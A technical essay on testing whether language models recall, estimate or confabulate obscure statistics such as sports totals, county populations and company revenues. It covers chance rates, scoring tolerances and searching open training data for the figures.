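# Using obscure statistics to tell memorized recall from confabulation in language models

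## Recall, estimation and confabulation

Developers train a large language model to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection of documents, such as web pages and books. Training leaves many facts in the model, which it can later reproduce without looking anything up, but the model also produces wrong figures in the same fluent, assured manner. Readers will often notice an error about a famous fact, but most don't know a reserve player's rebounds in one season or the population of a small county, and the wording of the answer gives them little help. Researchers therefore use tables of obscure statistics, where the true values are on record, to work out where a model's figures come from. They ask the questions closed-book, which means the model must answer from its weights alone (the internal numbers that training sets), without search, tools or supplied documents.

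Suppose a small listed company had revenue of $41.3 million in 1997. A language model can produce a figure for that revenue in four ways. In *recall*, it reproduces the correct figure, which it stored from the company's annual report in its training text. In *estimation*, it has stored nothing about 1997 but infers revenue of about $40 million from what it stored about the company's 1996 sales and its industry. In *confabulation*, it states a specific figure as fact without a stored record of it, such as $27.6 million, based only on what revenues tend to look like. Finally, it may accurately recall a *mislearned value*, a figure that was already wrong in its training text, such as $43.1 million from a web page that swapped two digits.

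Estimation and confabulation can overlap. "About $40 million, going by the years on either side" is only an estimate. "Revenue in 1997 was $40.2 million", if based on the same inference, is also a confabulation because it presents the inference as a recorded figure. When a prompt allows only a number, the two are hard to tell apart because the model can't mark its answer as an estimate.

### From training text to a figure

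The first and largest stage of training is *pretraining*, in which the developer runs the model over the text collection and adjusts the weights so that the model gives a high probability to whatever comes next. The model works in *tokens*, chunks of text that may be a word, part of a word or a few digits. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "DEEPSEEK", which might break into D, EEP, SEE and K. To generate text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, the software picks one, and the process repeats. A revenue figure usually takes several of these steps. This procedure never requires the model to look for a record and report whether it found one, so the model produces stored and invented figures in the same way.

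*Temperature* controls how the software picks each token. At temperature T, a token with raw score z gets a weight of exp(z/T), and its probability of selection is that weight divided by the sum of all the weights. If two candidate first digits have probabilities of 60% and 40% at temperature 1, they have probabilities of 69% and 31% at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0 the software, by convention, always picks the token with the highest score. The model will then normally give the same made-up figure on every run, so repetition at temperature 0 is not evidence of recall.

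A model also cannot recall a figure first published after its *knowledge cutoff*, the date after which its training data holds little or nothing. A revenue from 1997 predates the cutoff, but it may be hard to recall because it is rare in the training text. Text mentions a few companies constantly and most of them hardly ever. This pattern is close to Zipf's law, under which the frequency of the k-th most mentioned item is proportional to 1/k^α. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) fitted this curve to 65,026 concepts in OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly works, and found an α of about 1.23. At that value, the tenth concept gets one mention for every 17 of the first, and the thousandth gets one for every 4,900. Companies need not follow the same exponent, but a small firm's old accounts surely lie far out in this *long tail* of rarely mentioned items.

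Language models' errors on obscure facts are partly a matter of statistics. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. Nothing else about a person predicts a birthday, so a model that has not stored the date has nothing to infer it from. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for arbitrary facts like this, the error rate of a model fresh from pretraining is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthdays in the training text appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong, even if every training document is correct. The proof assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match actual frequencies. Pretraining tends to produce calibration, but later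 training can undo it.

A company's revenue is easier to estimate than a person's birthday, because last year's revenue narrows down this year's. A model that hasn't memorized the figure can still get close to it, so a close answer alone is weak evidence of recall.

### What a right or a wrong answer proves

A correct answer doesn't prove that a model has memorized the fact. A model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" may have memorized her birthplace, or it may have guessed from her Swedish-sounding name. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) uses this example and re-examines an older collection of 1,209 facts that researchers had treated as known to GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model, because it completed them correctly. The paper finds that 510 of the completions probably relied on shortcuts of this kind and that 365 concerned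 subjects too obscure for memorization to be likely. Even if all 365 are also among the 510, 42% of the supposed knowledge is in doubt.

They also asked the models about invented people, whom no training text describes. Some answers still stayed consistent across five or more rewordings of the question. Those answers can only come from shortcuts, so consistency under rewording does not establish recall either.

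A model's answers about official statistics show the same mixture. In *Revealing economic facts*, Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025) had Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, complete sentences such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was". For many US counties, mostly populous ones, the model wrote the exact population. An exact six-digit match is hard to explain except by recall. On other variables, its answers clustered on a few values, as they would if the model were falling back on typical figures, which will sometimes be correct.

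A model can hold information about a statistic even when its written answer is wrong. Buckmann and colleagues fitted a simple linear formula to the model's hidden states, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. For less common statistics, such as the share of mortgages at least 90 days overdue, this formula ranked the counties substantially better than the written answers did. It did not reproduce exact values, so the extra information in the hidden states looks more like material for a good estimate than the figure itself.

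In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence that models store facts they fail to recall. They tested storage and recall separately on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave a model the article's text up to the point where the answer appears, and counted the fact as encoded if more than half of the graded responses were right. To test recall, they asked plain questions in two phrasings and two directions (where Oasis played its first gig, and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club) and required success on all four. The strongest models tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95–98% of the facts. Yet they failed to recall 26–34% of them when answering directly, and 11–12% even when allowed to write out reasoning first.

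Rarity reduced recall more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro's storage rate fell from 99.5% for the most-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages to 94.5% for the least-viewed fifth, while its direct recall of stored facts fell from 84.6% to 63.3%.

Requiring four successes out of four makes recall look somewhat worse than a single question would. More seriously, anything with a Wikipedia article is prominent compared with a small company's accounts, so the share of old revenue figures that a model has stored is probably far below 95%. The result still shows that an error doesn't prove the model hasn't stored the fact.

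### "Hallucination" and "confabulation"

Most people call all of these errors hallucinations. According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), the word first referred to machine translations that were unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers on summarization then applied it to statements that the source document did not support, including true ones, and it later spread to fluent falsehoods in general. Liu and colleagues argue that each definition assumes its own standard of truth, such as a document, a database or the world, and that people who build tests should say which standard they are using.

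Whether a model's answer about an obscure statistic counts as a hallucination can depend on the standard used. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built largely at Meta, uses "hallucination" only for conflict with the training data or the prompt, and treats conflict with the world as a separate failure of factuality. By this definition, the $43.1 million from the faulty web page is false but not a hallucination.

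Outsiders seldom have a model's training data, so Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a stand-in, assuming that most advanced models trained on it. For *HALoGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) searched open training datasets for the facts that models had got wrong. When models misstated where US senators went to college, the correct information was often in the training text. When models recommended software packages that do not exist, the false names were often there too, so these errors were closer to copying than to invention. In other cases, the search found neither the correct fact nor the false one.

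In medicine, "confabulation" means the false accounts that some patients with brain damage give to fill gaps in memory, with no intent to deceive. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use the term only for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gave the right protein variant (KRAS G12C) and sometimes a wrong one (G12D). This narrow definition suits their method, which measures the spread of repeated answers. They explicitly exclude errors that a model repeats because it learned them from bad data.

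Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use "confabulation" in almost the opposite sense, although Yarin Gal is an author of both papers. They call an error a confabulation only if no rewording, instruction or change of temperature brings out the correct answer. If one does, they call the error a "semantic illusion". A wrong answer about sotorasib, a confabulation by the 2024 definition, would be a semantic illusion by this one.

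Others use "confabulation" more broadly. Smith and colleagues apply it to factual recall errors in general. NIST's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), a companion to the US standards agency's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, applies it to any false content that a system presents confidently, including content at odds with the prompt.

| Usage of "confabulation" | Made-up figure that changes between runs | Made-up figure that stays the same | Error copied from a source |
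|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | yes | yes | yes |
| Smith and colleagues | yes | yes | yes |
| Farquhar and colleagues | yes | no | no |
| Kim and colleagues | only if no variant of the question yields the true figure | same condition | same condition |
| Adopted here | yes | yes | no |

The last row is the sense given at the start: a specific figure, stated as fact, with no stored record of it behind the answer. This excludes mislearned values, estimates marked as estimates, refusals, and contradictions of a document in the prompt. It includes made-up figures that happen to be correct, and cases where the weights store the true figure but the question fails to bring it out and the model states another number. Because nobody can simply read off what the weights hold, any verdict of confabulation is an inference.

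### Why the cause of an error matters

If the 1997 revenue isn't stored in the model's weights, someone has to supply it in a prompt document or through further training. If it is stored but the question failed to elicit it, a different approach to the same model may be enough. Letting models reason before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that Calderon and colleagues had classified as stored but not directly recalled, compared with 5–20% of those classified as not stored. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers on hallucination and found that 15% concluded that models needed external knowledge. Most of those papers had not tested whether the error would disappear under another phrasing or setting.

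Their test counts knowledge as accessible if the model answers correctly on at least one of about ten rewordings. This is reasonable for a protein but risky for a statistic with a narrow range. Someone with a 5% chance of guessing an unemployment rate correctly on each try has a 40% chance of getting it right at least once in ten independent tries.

Models guess without grounds more because of incentives than because of what they know. Kalai and colleagues point out that most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model tuned to score well should always guess. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1−t) points for each error. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is then p − (1−p)·t/(1−t), which is positive only when p exceeds t. At a threshold of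 0.9, each error loses nine points. Such scoring could stop a model from inventing the company's revenue, but it would not add to the facts the model has stored.

If the model has mislearned the value, it may well give $43.1 million with high probability on every run. Asking again or setting a confidence threshold won't catch that error, so someone has to check the figure against the company's accounts.

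## Why statistical tables suit the test

General knowledge is hard to grade. In *LLMPEDIA*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had three families of models write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory, then checked a sample of the claims against Wikipedia and selected web pages. In a random sample, 68.4% of the claims were true, but another 30.5% could not be confirmed or refuted with the evidence available. Those claims might be obscure knowledge or plausible invention. A table of statistics mostly avoids this problem. If the National Basketball Association (NBA) credits a reserve with 143 rebounds in a season, an answer of 134 is wrong.

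The player's name doesn't help much either. "Astrid Lindgren" suggests Sweden, but no name suggests 143 rebounds rather than 134.

A table supplies thousands of questions of the same form. Each *cell* holds one figure, identified by an entity, an attribute and usually a date, so a tester can write "How many rebounds did this player have in this season?" once and fill in the names and years from the table. Because the wording stays the same, differences in accuracy come from the cells. Hu, Rao and colleagues (2026) generated 2,400 text questions from NBA records this way in *Towards Comprehensive Basketball Understanding*.

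The same question can be asked about famous and obscure entities, and a test needs both. If a model gets everything wrong, the test can't measure the effect of obscurity. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, answered none of 26 questions about baseball, American football and tennis champions correctly. It failed on all ten well-known events and all ten obscure ones, and the study dropped sport from its main analysis.

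Most cells have *neighbouring cells* that differ in one respect, such as the same player's total for the previous season or a teammate's total for the same season. If the model wrongly answers 151, and the player had 151 rebounds the year before, the error is a clue to where the figure came from.

Statistics also come out on known dates, so cells published after a model's knowledge cutoff can serve as a control, because any correct answers there come from estimation or luck. Kotawala (2026), in *NumLeak*, set aside 14 months of stock-market returns from 2025 and 2026 as such a control. *Moneyball with LLMs* (2025) separates cricket matches played before 2025 from those played in the first five months of that year. Without later data, it can be impossible to tell memory from skill. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, point out that an accurate "forecast" is consistent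 with both once a model has seen the outcome.

### Box scores, census tables and annual filings

A basketball *box score* is the table for one game, with a row for each player and columns for minutes, points, rebounds and so on. The league publishes it the same night and seldom changes it. Stars and reserves each get one row, so every copy of the table gives the model one exposure to each player's figures. If the model is more accurate on the star's figures, it has probably also learned them from game reports and other text.

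Season totals make better questions than single-game statistics, which are small numbers and so easier to guess. If a reserve gets exactly two rebounds in a quarter of the games, someone who always answers "2" will be right a quarter of the time. *Penalized Regression Models for the NBA* (2013) treats a box score as a grid of statistics for 12 players and adds up the 82 grids of a season. A guess is unlikely to match a total like 143 by chance.

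With a census table, one form of question can cover places of very different prominence. The 2020 US census counted about 10 million people in Los Angeles County and 64 in Loving County, Texas. Most counts have four or more digits, so a lucky exact match is unlikely. However, the question usually reveals the state, which narrows the plausible incomes and house prices, and a county's population changes little from one year to the next. Questions of this kind also need named rows, which rules out tables of anonymous individuals such as the census-derived Adult dataset.

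Companies listed in the US file an annual report, usually on Form 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The report has a filing date and usually gives revenue to the nearest thousand or million dollars. The filers range from giants to firms that almost nobody writes about. Revenue swings more from year to year than population does, so it is harder to guess. A company's 1997 revenue also reappears in its next few filings for comparison, which adds exposures in training. But a company that sells a division in 1998 may restate its 1997 revenue without that division, leaving two official figures for that year.

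### Faults that can spoil a question

Some cells in a table can be calculated from others. A basketball player's points equal twice the two-point baskets, plus three times the three-point baskets, plus the free throws. Quarterly revenues add up to annual revenue, and county populations add up to the state's. A model could therefore recall the parts and add them to get an exact total it never stored, particularly if the prompt lets it reason first. Rebounds are safer to test than points, because offensive and defensive rebounds are probably no better known than their total.

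Sports records are sometimes revised, but revisions are a bigger problem for economic data. In 1999 Major League Baseball raised Hack Wilson's runs batted in for the 1930 season from 190 to 191. The US government repeatedly revises its gross domestic product (GDP) figures. In *Total Recall?*, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, for past quarterly GDP growth. When they requested the fully revised figures, the answers behaved like a blend, with a weight of about 59% on the revised figures and 41% on the first releases. When they requested the first releases, the weights were 34% on the revised figures and 66% on the first releases. They averaged ten answers per quarter, so the model may have mixed the two versions within each answer or given different versions on different runs. Either way, a tester who accepts only one version will mark some genuine recall as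 error.

One name can also cover several quantities. "Rebounds" may mean a season total or an average per game, with or without the playoffs. A county's population may be the census count for 1 April or the official estimate for 1 July. Before 1991 the headline measure of US output was gross national product, not GDP, and Crane and colleagues noticed that the model's reasoning partly accounted for this. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026), which tested models on official statistics for African countries, dealt with conflicting surveys by using the same source for each indicator in all 54 countries.

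For companies, the year is ambiguous. A fiscal year that ends in June 1997 includes the second half of 1996. If the company grows by 15% a year, its revenue for that fiscal year will be about 7% below its revenue for calendar 1997. A scorer who checks against the calendar-year figure and allows only a 2% error will mark a model wrong for correctly recalling the fiscal-year figure. Allowing a 10% error avoids this.

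A single document can also supply many cells. In *NaijaFacts*, 81 of the 100 questions about Nigeria draw on one survey report, so a model that had memorized that report could answer most of them. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that the set contains fewer independent facts than questions.

### The chance rate

The most serious fault is that many statistics are easy to guess. The *chance rate* is how often the scoring would accept the answers of a well-informed guesser who never saw the cell. Suppose the guesser's errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the scorer accepts any answer within a tolerance t of the truth. Then

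chance rate = 2Φ(t/σ) − 1,

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

For the small company's 1997 revenue, the guesser knows the 1996 revenue and adds average growth. If growth varies with a standard deviation of 15% and the tolerance is 10%, then t/σ is 0.67, Φ is 0.75, and the chance rate is about 50%. A model could be marked right on about half of such questions without having stored a single 1997 figure. The chance rate falls to 11% with a tolerance of 2%, and to 5% with a tolerance of 1%.

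How strict a tolerance is depends on how much the series varies. Kotawala asked models for monthly values of several public series and counted how many answers fell within 0.25 percentage points. The US unemployment rate moves by about 0.1 points a month, so repeating last month's rate passes 99% of the time. Monthly stock returns have a standard deviation of about 4.5 points, so always answering with the long-run average passes about 4% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each passed all 30 unemployment questions. On questions about the US stock market's return above Treasury bills, Opus passed 60% and Sonnet 35%. These lower scores are much better evidence of recall, and Kotawala also notes that the unemployment result is weak evidence.

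| Cell | What the guesser knows | σ | Scoring | Chance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | last year's revenue | 15% | within 10% | 50% |
| Annual revenue | last year's revenue | 15% | within 1% | 5% |
| Unemployment rate | last month's rate | 0.1 points | within 0.25 points | 99% |
| Unemployment rate | last month's rate | 0.1 points | exact, to one decimal place | 38% |
| Monthly stock return | long-run average | 4.5 points | within 0.25 points | 4% |
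| Population of a county of 50,000 | last year's population | 1% (assumed) | within 2% | 95% |
| Population of a county of 50,000 | last year's population | 1% (assumed) | exact | 0.08% |

The county population question is a nearly useless test if answers within 2% count as correct, but a very demanding one if only an exact match counts.

The chance rate is higher for a guesser who remembers the monthly return of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. In Kotawala's data, this return has a correlation of about 0.99 with the market return that the models had to give. An estimate based on it would typically miss by only about 0.6 points (σ = 4.5 × √(1 − 0.99²)), which raises the chance rate from 4% to roughly 31%. Opus's 60% is still well above that, but Sonnet's 35% is close to it. Sonnet also gave the S&P 500 return to within 0.25 points on 85% of questions, so it may have been estimating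 the market return from its memory of the S&P 500.

Correcting accuracy for guessing gives a rough estimate of recall. If a model recalls a share R of the cells and guesses the rest correctly at the chance rate c, its accuracy is A = R + (1 − R)c, so R = (A − c)/(1 − c). An accuracy of 60% implies 58% recall if the chance rate is 4%, but only 20% if it is 50%. The formula assumes that the model guesses as well as the imagined guesser behind c. If the model guesses worse than that, the formula underestimates its recall.

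Real data rarely follow a bell curve. Company growth rates, for example, tend to include many small changes and a few huge ones, so more guesses fall close to the truth than the formula predicts. It is therefore better to measure the chance rate than to calculate it, by applying the guessing rule to the actual table and counting the cells it gets right.

The chance rate can also distort comparisons over time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's typical error on revised GDP growth fell from 3.1 points for the 1960s to 1.1 for the 2010s. This could be because the training data has less text about the earlier decades, but the economy was also more volatile then. Crane and colleagues warn that a model that only tracks a smoothed average would show the same pattern.

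### Choosing cells and tolerances

When the tolerance is narrow, the chance rate is roughly 0.8 × t/σ. To keep it at 5% or below, a tester can allow an error of at most about one sixteenth of σ. That is about 0.9% for the revenue question, 0.28 points for monthly stock returns (close to the 0.25 that Kotawala used), and 0.006 points for the unemployment rate. The published unemployment rate has only one decimal place, so no tolerance works for that question, and the tester should ask for a figure with more digits, such as the number of unemployed people in one county.

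The tolerance for a correct answer has to be wide enough to allow for rounding. If a filing gives revenue of $41,317 thousand, news stories will report $41.3 million, and a model that recalls the news story deserves credit. Rounding to the nearest tenth of a million can shift this figure by up to 0.12%. A tolerance of 0.5% covers that and keeps the rate of chance matches under 3%.

It helps to report exact matches separately from answers that are only within the tolerance, because a model that recalls a figure should usually reproduce it to the last published digit, whereas estimates should scatter smoothly around the truth. Kotawala also argues against relying on a single score. Someone who always says that the market rose will get the direction right in most months, so *NumLeak* combines the direction with the correlation, the average error and the share of close answers. Opus 4.7 did well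 on all four measures for the stock market, getting 97% of directions right with a correlation of 0.99 and an average error of 0.29 points.

The best cells have several digits, differ a lot from their neighbours and can't be calculated from other cells. The question should state the definition, the period and, where versions differ, the source. If two respectable sources still disagree, the tester can drop the cell or accept both values, though accepting both roughly doubles the chance of a correct guess. Drawing cells from many separate reports avoids the clustering in *NaijaFacts*.

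The number of questions matters more when guesses are more likely to be right. On 100 independent questions with a chance rate of 50%, luck typically moves the score by about 5 points in either direction, so a model should score about 60% before it is credited with recall, compared with 10% when the chance rate is 5%.

Cells from after the knowledge cutoff provide a check on this, because they show how accurately the model guesses. They probably understate its accuracy on older cells a little, since a guess at a 1997 figure may draw on the figures for both 1996 and 1998, while a guess at a figure from after the cutoff can draw only on earlier years.

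### Closed-book tests on sport and census figures

Corvi's *Measuring LLM Hallucinations in Stats-Rich Domains (Cricket T20)* (2025) is an informal example of such a test. It put 100 questions to each model about single matches of T20, a short form of cricket, using scorecards from the website Cricsheet. The prompt told models to return "no answer" if they were unsure. One model could search the web, and it answered 96% of the questions and got 88% of them right. The others worked closed-book:

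| Model | Answered | Right | Wrong | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35 | 27 | 8 | 77% |
| GPT-4o mini | 37 | 14 | 23 | 38% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5 | 2 | 3 | 40% |

These are all older models, and the samples are small. GPT-5's 77% comes from 35 answers, so its 95% confidence interval is about 61% to 88%. GPT-5 mini's interval is 12% to 77%, so its accuracy is essentially unknown.

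Lucky guesses are a further problem. Three of the ten question types had only two possible answers: who won the toss, whether that team chose to bat or field, and who won the match. If the types were equally common, guessing at random on those questions alone would give about 15 right answers, one more than GPT-4o mini got in total. GPT-5's 27 are harder to attribute to luck, although a guesser who knew which team was stronger would do better than chance. Corvi did not report accuracy by question type, which would have helped to settle this. Its conclusion that models can't realistically memorize the long tail of such statistics goes well beyond what 100 questions about one sport can support.

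The basketball questions that Hu and colleagues generated are far more numerous, but they are multiple choice with four options, so blind guessing scores 25%. They also come from records of the 2025–26 season, whose figures a model with an earlier cutoff can't have stored.

Many other sports benchmarks put the game data in the prompt, so they test reading and adding up rather than recall. *SportsMetrics* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) gave models play-by-play descriptions of basketball and American football games and had them work out the scores and statistics. *Moneyball with LLMs* also supplies the text of the games. Memory can still affect the results of such tests. Renaming the players in *SportsMetrics* significantly lowered every model's performance, which suggests that the models were partly guessing team scores from familiar names.

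The evidence on census and survey figures is more substantial. *LocalBench* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2025) uses 34 indicators for 180 US counties, split equally between urban, suburban and rural areas. The indicators include median household income, the share of residents who have stayed in the same home for over five years, and the number of ballots cast in 2020. Half of the 6,120 questions ask for a number and half ask for a comparison between counties. Gao and colleagues accepted numerical answers within 2% of the true value. Without web search, accuracy ranged from 2.2% for a small Qwen3 model to 12.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

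Even those low scores may not reflect recall. If median household income varies between counties with a standard deviation of 25%, always answering with the typical income would score about 6%. GPT-4.1 scored 6.2% across all the numerical questions. A 2% tolerance is also far stricter for some indicators than for others, since it allows an error of 1.6 percentage points on a share of 80% but only 0.06 on a share of 3%. Listing each indicator's score beside its chance rate would be more informative than the average.

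*NaijaFacts* covers newer models and compares countries directly. Afolabi and colleagues asked the same 100 questions, mostly about population and health, for Nigeria, the UK and the US. In English, eight models averaged 49–50% correct on the UK and US and 20% on Nigeria. The three strongest (GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6) scored 66–79% on the UK and US but no more than 29% on Nigeria. Claude Opus 5 also answered a larger set of questions on all 54 African countries. It correctly answered 96% of those on culture and 98% of those on politics, but only 26% of the 5,358 on statistics.

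The questions match across countries, so wording is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Part of it could still come from better estimation, since a model that knows more neighbouring figures for the US can guess more closely. The scoring makes this more likely, because an AI judge graded the answers and accepted numbers that were "very close", such as 89% for 88.9%. The Nigerian score also includes eleven questions about the statistical system itself, such as what an abbreviation stands for. Models got 59.8% of those right, against 8.6% of the questions drawn from Nigeria's 2024 health survey.

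Afolabi and colleagues suspect that the cause is the format of the sources. All of the figures are public, but most are in tables inside PDF reports, while training text is largely running prose, so a public figure can still hardly appear in it. Testing this hypothesis would mean searching the training text for the figures.

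## Finding and counting a figure in open training data

Most developers of open-weight models release only the weights, but the Allen Institute for AI also publishes the training text for its OLMo models. The research group EleutherAI did the same for its Pythia models, which it trained on a collection named the Pile. Anyone can search this text to check whether a reserve basketball player's total of 143 rebounds appears in it, count the documents that contain the figure, and read the surrounding text. Testers need indirect methods for models whose training data is secret.

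The Pile has 211 million documents, and the training data of OLMo 2 32B Instruct, a 2025 model, has 3.16 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. Reading all of that for every question would be far too slow, so researchers build an index first.

### How an index finds a string

*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes a search engine built on a *suffix array*. A suffix is everything from one position in a text to its end. The paper's example text, "aabaca", has six suffixes, which in alphabetical order are a, aabaca, abaca, aca, baca and ca. The suffix array is the list of their starting positions in that order, which is 6, 1, 2, 4, 3 and 5. Suffixes that begin with the same string are next to each other in the list. To count "a", the engine finds the first and last suffixes that begin with it, which are the first and fourth entries, so "a" occurs four times. Only the third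 entry begins with "ab", so "ab" occurs once, at position 2.

The sorting happens once, and after that searches are fast. The engine compares the string with the middle entry of the list, discards the half that can't contain it, and repeats. For 4.6 trillion tokens, it takes about 42 halvings to find each end of the block. On a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens, infini-gram counted a string in under 20 milliseconds on average, however long or common it was. The main drawback is the size of the index, which needs seven bytes per token, or about 32 terabytes for OLMo 2's training data.

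Because every entry is a position, the engine can also find where the document at that position begins and ends, and display it. This lets a tester read each match as well as count it.

The engine also accepts paired searches, such as a player's name AND "143", but infini-gram's documentation page, *API Endpoint*, lists two limits. First, the two strings must be within 100 tokens of each other by default, and within 1,000 at most, so a search can miss an annual report that gives the company's name on the cover and its revenue many pages later. Second, if either string has more than 50,000 matches, as a number like 143 easily will, the engine checks only a random sample of those matches and can return zero for a pair that does occur together. It is safer to retrieve every document that names the player or company and then look for the figure in those.

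### From a model's answer to its sources

OLMoTrace works in the opposite direction. It starts from a model's response and finds the parts that occur word for word in the training data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe five steps:

1. Find the longest matching passages. For each token in the response, the tool looks up everything from that token onward in the sorted list. The full string is rarely there, but the longest match must be with one of the two suffixes on either side of where it would go. The tool drops passages that lie inside longer ones, run past the end of a sentence or line, or cut a word in half.
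2. Keep the most distinctive passages. The tool multiplies together the overall frequencies of a passage's tokens and keeps the passages with the lowest products, one for every 20 tokens of the response. A response of 458 tokens, the average in their speed test, yields 23.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each passage.
4. Merge overlapping passages, and merge extracts from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by how well their words match the prompt and the response.

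The first three steps are the slowest part and take about 4.5 seconds. In one example, OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, and the tool displayed web pages with the same wording.

This method works badly for answers about statistics because a bare "143" matches a vast number of documents. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, ran into this problem when they rebuilt the tool and traced the output of three open models. When they prompted with ordinary sentences, most of the outputs that matched a document in full were short, like "Thank you!". They also had to exclude strings of repeated symbols, which matched empty tables.

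A search for a full sentence, such as "He had 143 rebounds in 1987–88", may find no match if the training text gives the figure only in a table. The tool may also cut "$41.3 million" in two, because it doesn't let a match run past the end of a sentence and it treats a period token as the end.

Small changes in formatting can also break up matches. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name split a long match into short pieces that many documents shared. On passages of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points lower than a rival method at ranking the true source near the top. A match on a row of statistics should break up in the same way if one copy has 1,234 and another has 1234.

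### Why numbers are harder to find than prose

The same value can be written in many ways. 1,234 may appear as 1234, as 1.2 thousand, or as 1.234 in much of Europe. The small company's 1997 revenue might be 41,317 in a filing, in a column headed "in thousands", $41.3 million in a news story, and 41317000 in a data file. A tester has to search for every plausible form and count each document once. The rounded forms also match other figures, since $41.3 million covers everything from $41.25 million to $41.35 million.

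Searches for short numbers also pick up parts of longer ones. Most of infini-gram's indexes use the Llama 2 tokenizer, which splits every number into single digits, so a search for 143 also finds the start of 143,500. A related engine, infini-gram mini, searches by character, according to its *API Endpoint*, so it finds the end of 1,143 as well. With either engine, someone has to check the characters on both sides of each match.

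The figure may also have disappeared before training began. Developers convert web pages to plain text with a program called an extractor, and *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) compares three common ones. jusText usually deletes tables. trafilatura keeps the layout but sometimes loses the contents of cells. resiliparse separates cells with spaces but sometimes runs columns together. OLMo 2's pretraining text comes mostly from DCLM-Baseline, a web collection extracted with resiliparse. A reserve player's row might therefore survive as a name followed by a string of numbers, with the word "rebounds" hundreds of tokens away at the top of the table.

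The choice of extractor also affects which pages reach the training data. Li and colleagues ran the same quality filter on the output of all three extractors, and 61% of the pages that passed did so with only one extractor. Finding a table on the web, or even in a raw web crawl, doesn't prove that a model trained on it, so the tester has to search the processed text.

### Accidental matches

A document can contain the player's name and the number 143 without mentioning 143 rebounds. Madaan, Mittal and colleagues (2016), in *Numerical Relation Extraction with Minimal Supervision*, had this problem when they matched World Bank statistics to sentences about countries. They point out that only a few relations could link Bill Gates and Microsoft, whereas the possible links between India and 11% are hard to list. A few sentences, many of them tables of scores from games between national teams,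 produced 21% of the matches in their data. In *Distant supervision with Units and Keywords*, a program mistook a 3.2% rise in German industrial orders for the share of Germans who use the internet.

To judge whether a number of matches is surprising, a tester needs to know how many to expect by chance. If n documents name the entity, m documents contain the value, and the collection has N documents in total, then

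expected joint documents = n × m / N,

provided that the name and the value are unrelated.

Suppose that 2,000 of OLMo 2's 3.16 billion documents name the reserve, and that 1% of all documents, or 31.6 million, contain the number 143. (These counts and those below are invented.) The formula gives 2,000 × 0.01 = 20 documents that contain both. If the search finds 61, that looks like overwhelming evidence that the training text contains the player's rebound total.

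But the name and the number are related, because documents that name a reserve player are often pages of basketball statistics, which are full of three-digit numbers. A better baseline comes from searching the same 2,000 documents for wrong values, such as 141, 142, 144 and 146, leaving out round numbers and any that appear in another column of the player's statistics. If these wrong values appear in 58 documents each on average, then finding the true value in 61 is unremarkable.

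The tester can then make the search stricter by requiring the name, the season, the word "rebounds" and the value to appear within 50 tokens of each other. Suppose this leaves four documents for the true value and an average of 0.3 for each wrong value. The last column below gives the probability of finding at least that many documents by chance, if accidental matches follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare, independent events.

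| Search | Baseline | Expected | Found | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name and 143 in the same document | all documents | 20 | 61 | under one in a trillion |
| Name and 143 in the same document | wrong values | 58 | 61 | 36% |
| Name, season, "rebounds" and 143 within 50 tokens | wrong values | 0.3 | 4 | 0.03% |

The stricter search found far fewer documents but provides much better evidence. It misses tables whose headings are more than 50 tokens away. The 0.03% is also too low if the four documents are copies of one page, because a single coincidence would then account for all of them. With only four documents, the tester can read them all and check that 143 is this player's figure and not a teammate's.

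Longer numbers are much less likely to appear alongside a company's name by chance. If one document in 100,000 contains "41,317" and 2,000 documents name the company, the expected number containing both by chance is only 0.02, so the probability of at least one accidental match is about 2%.

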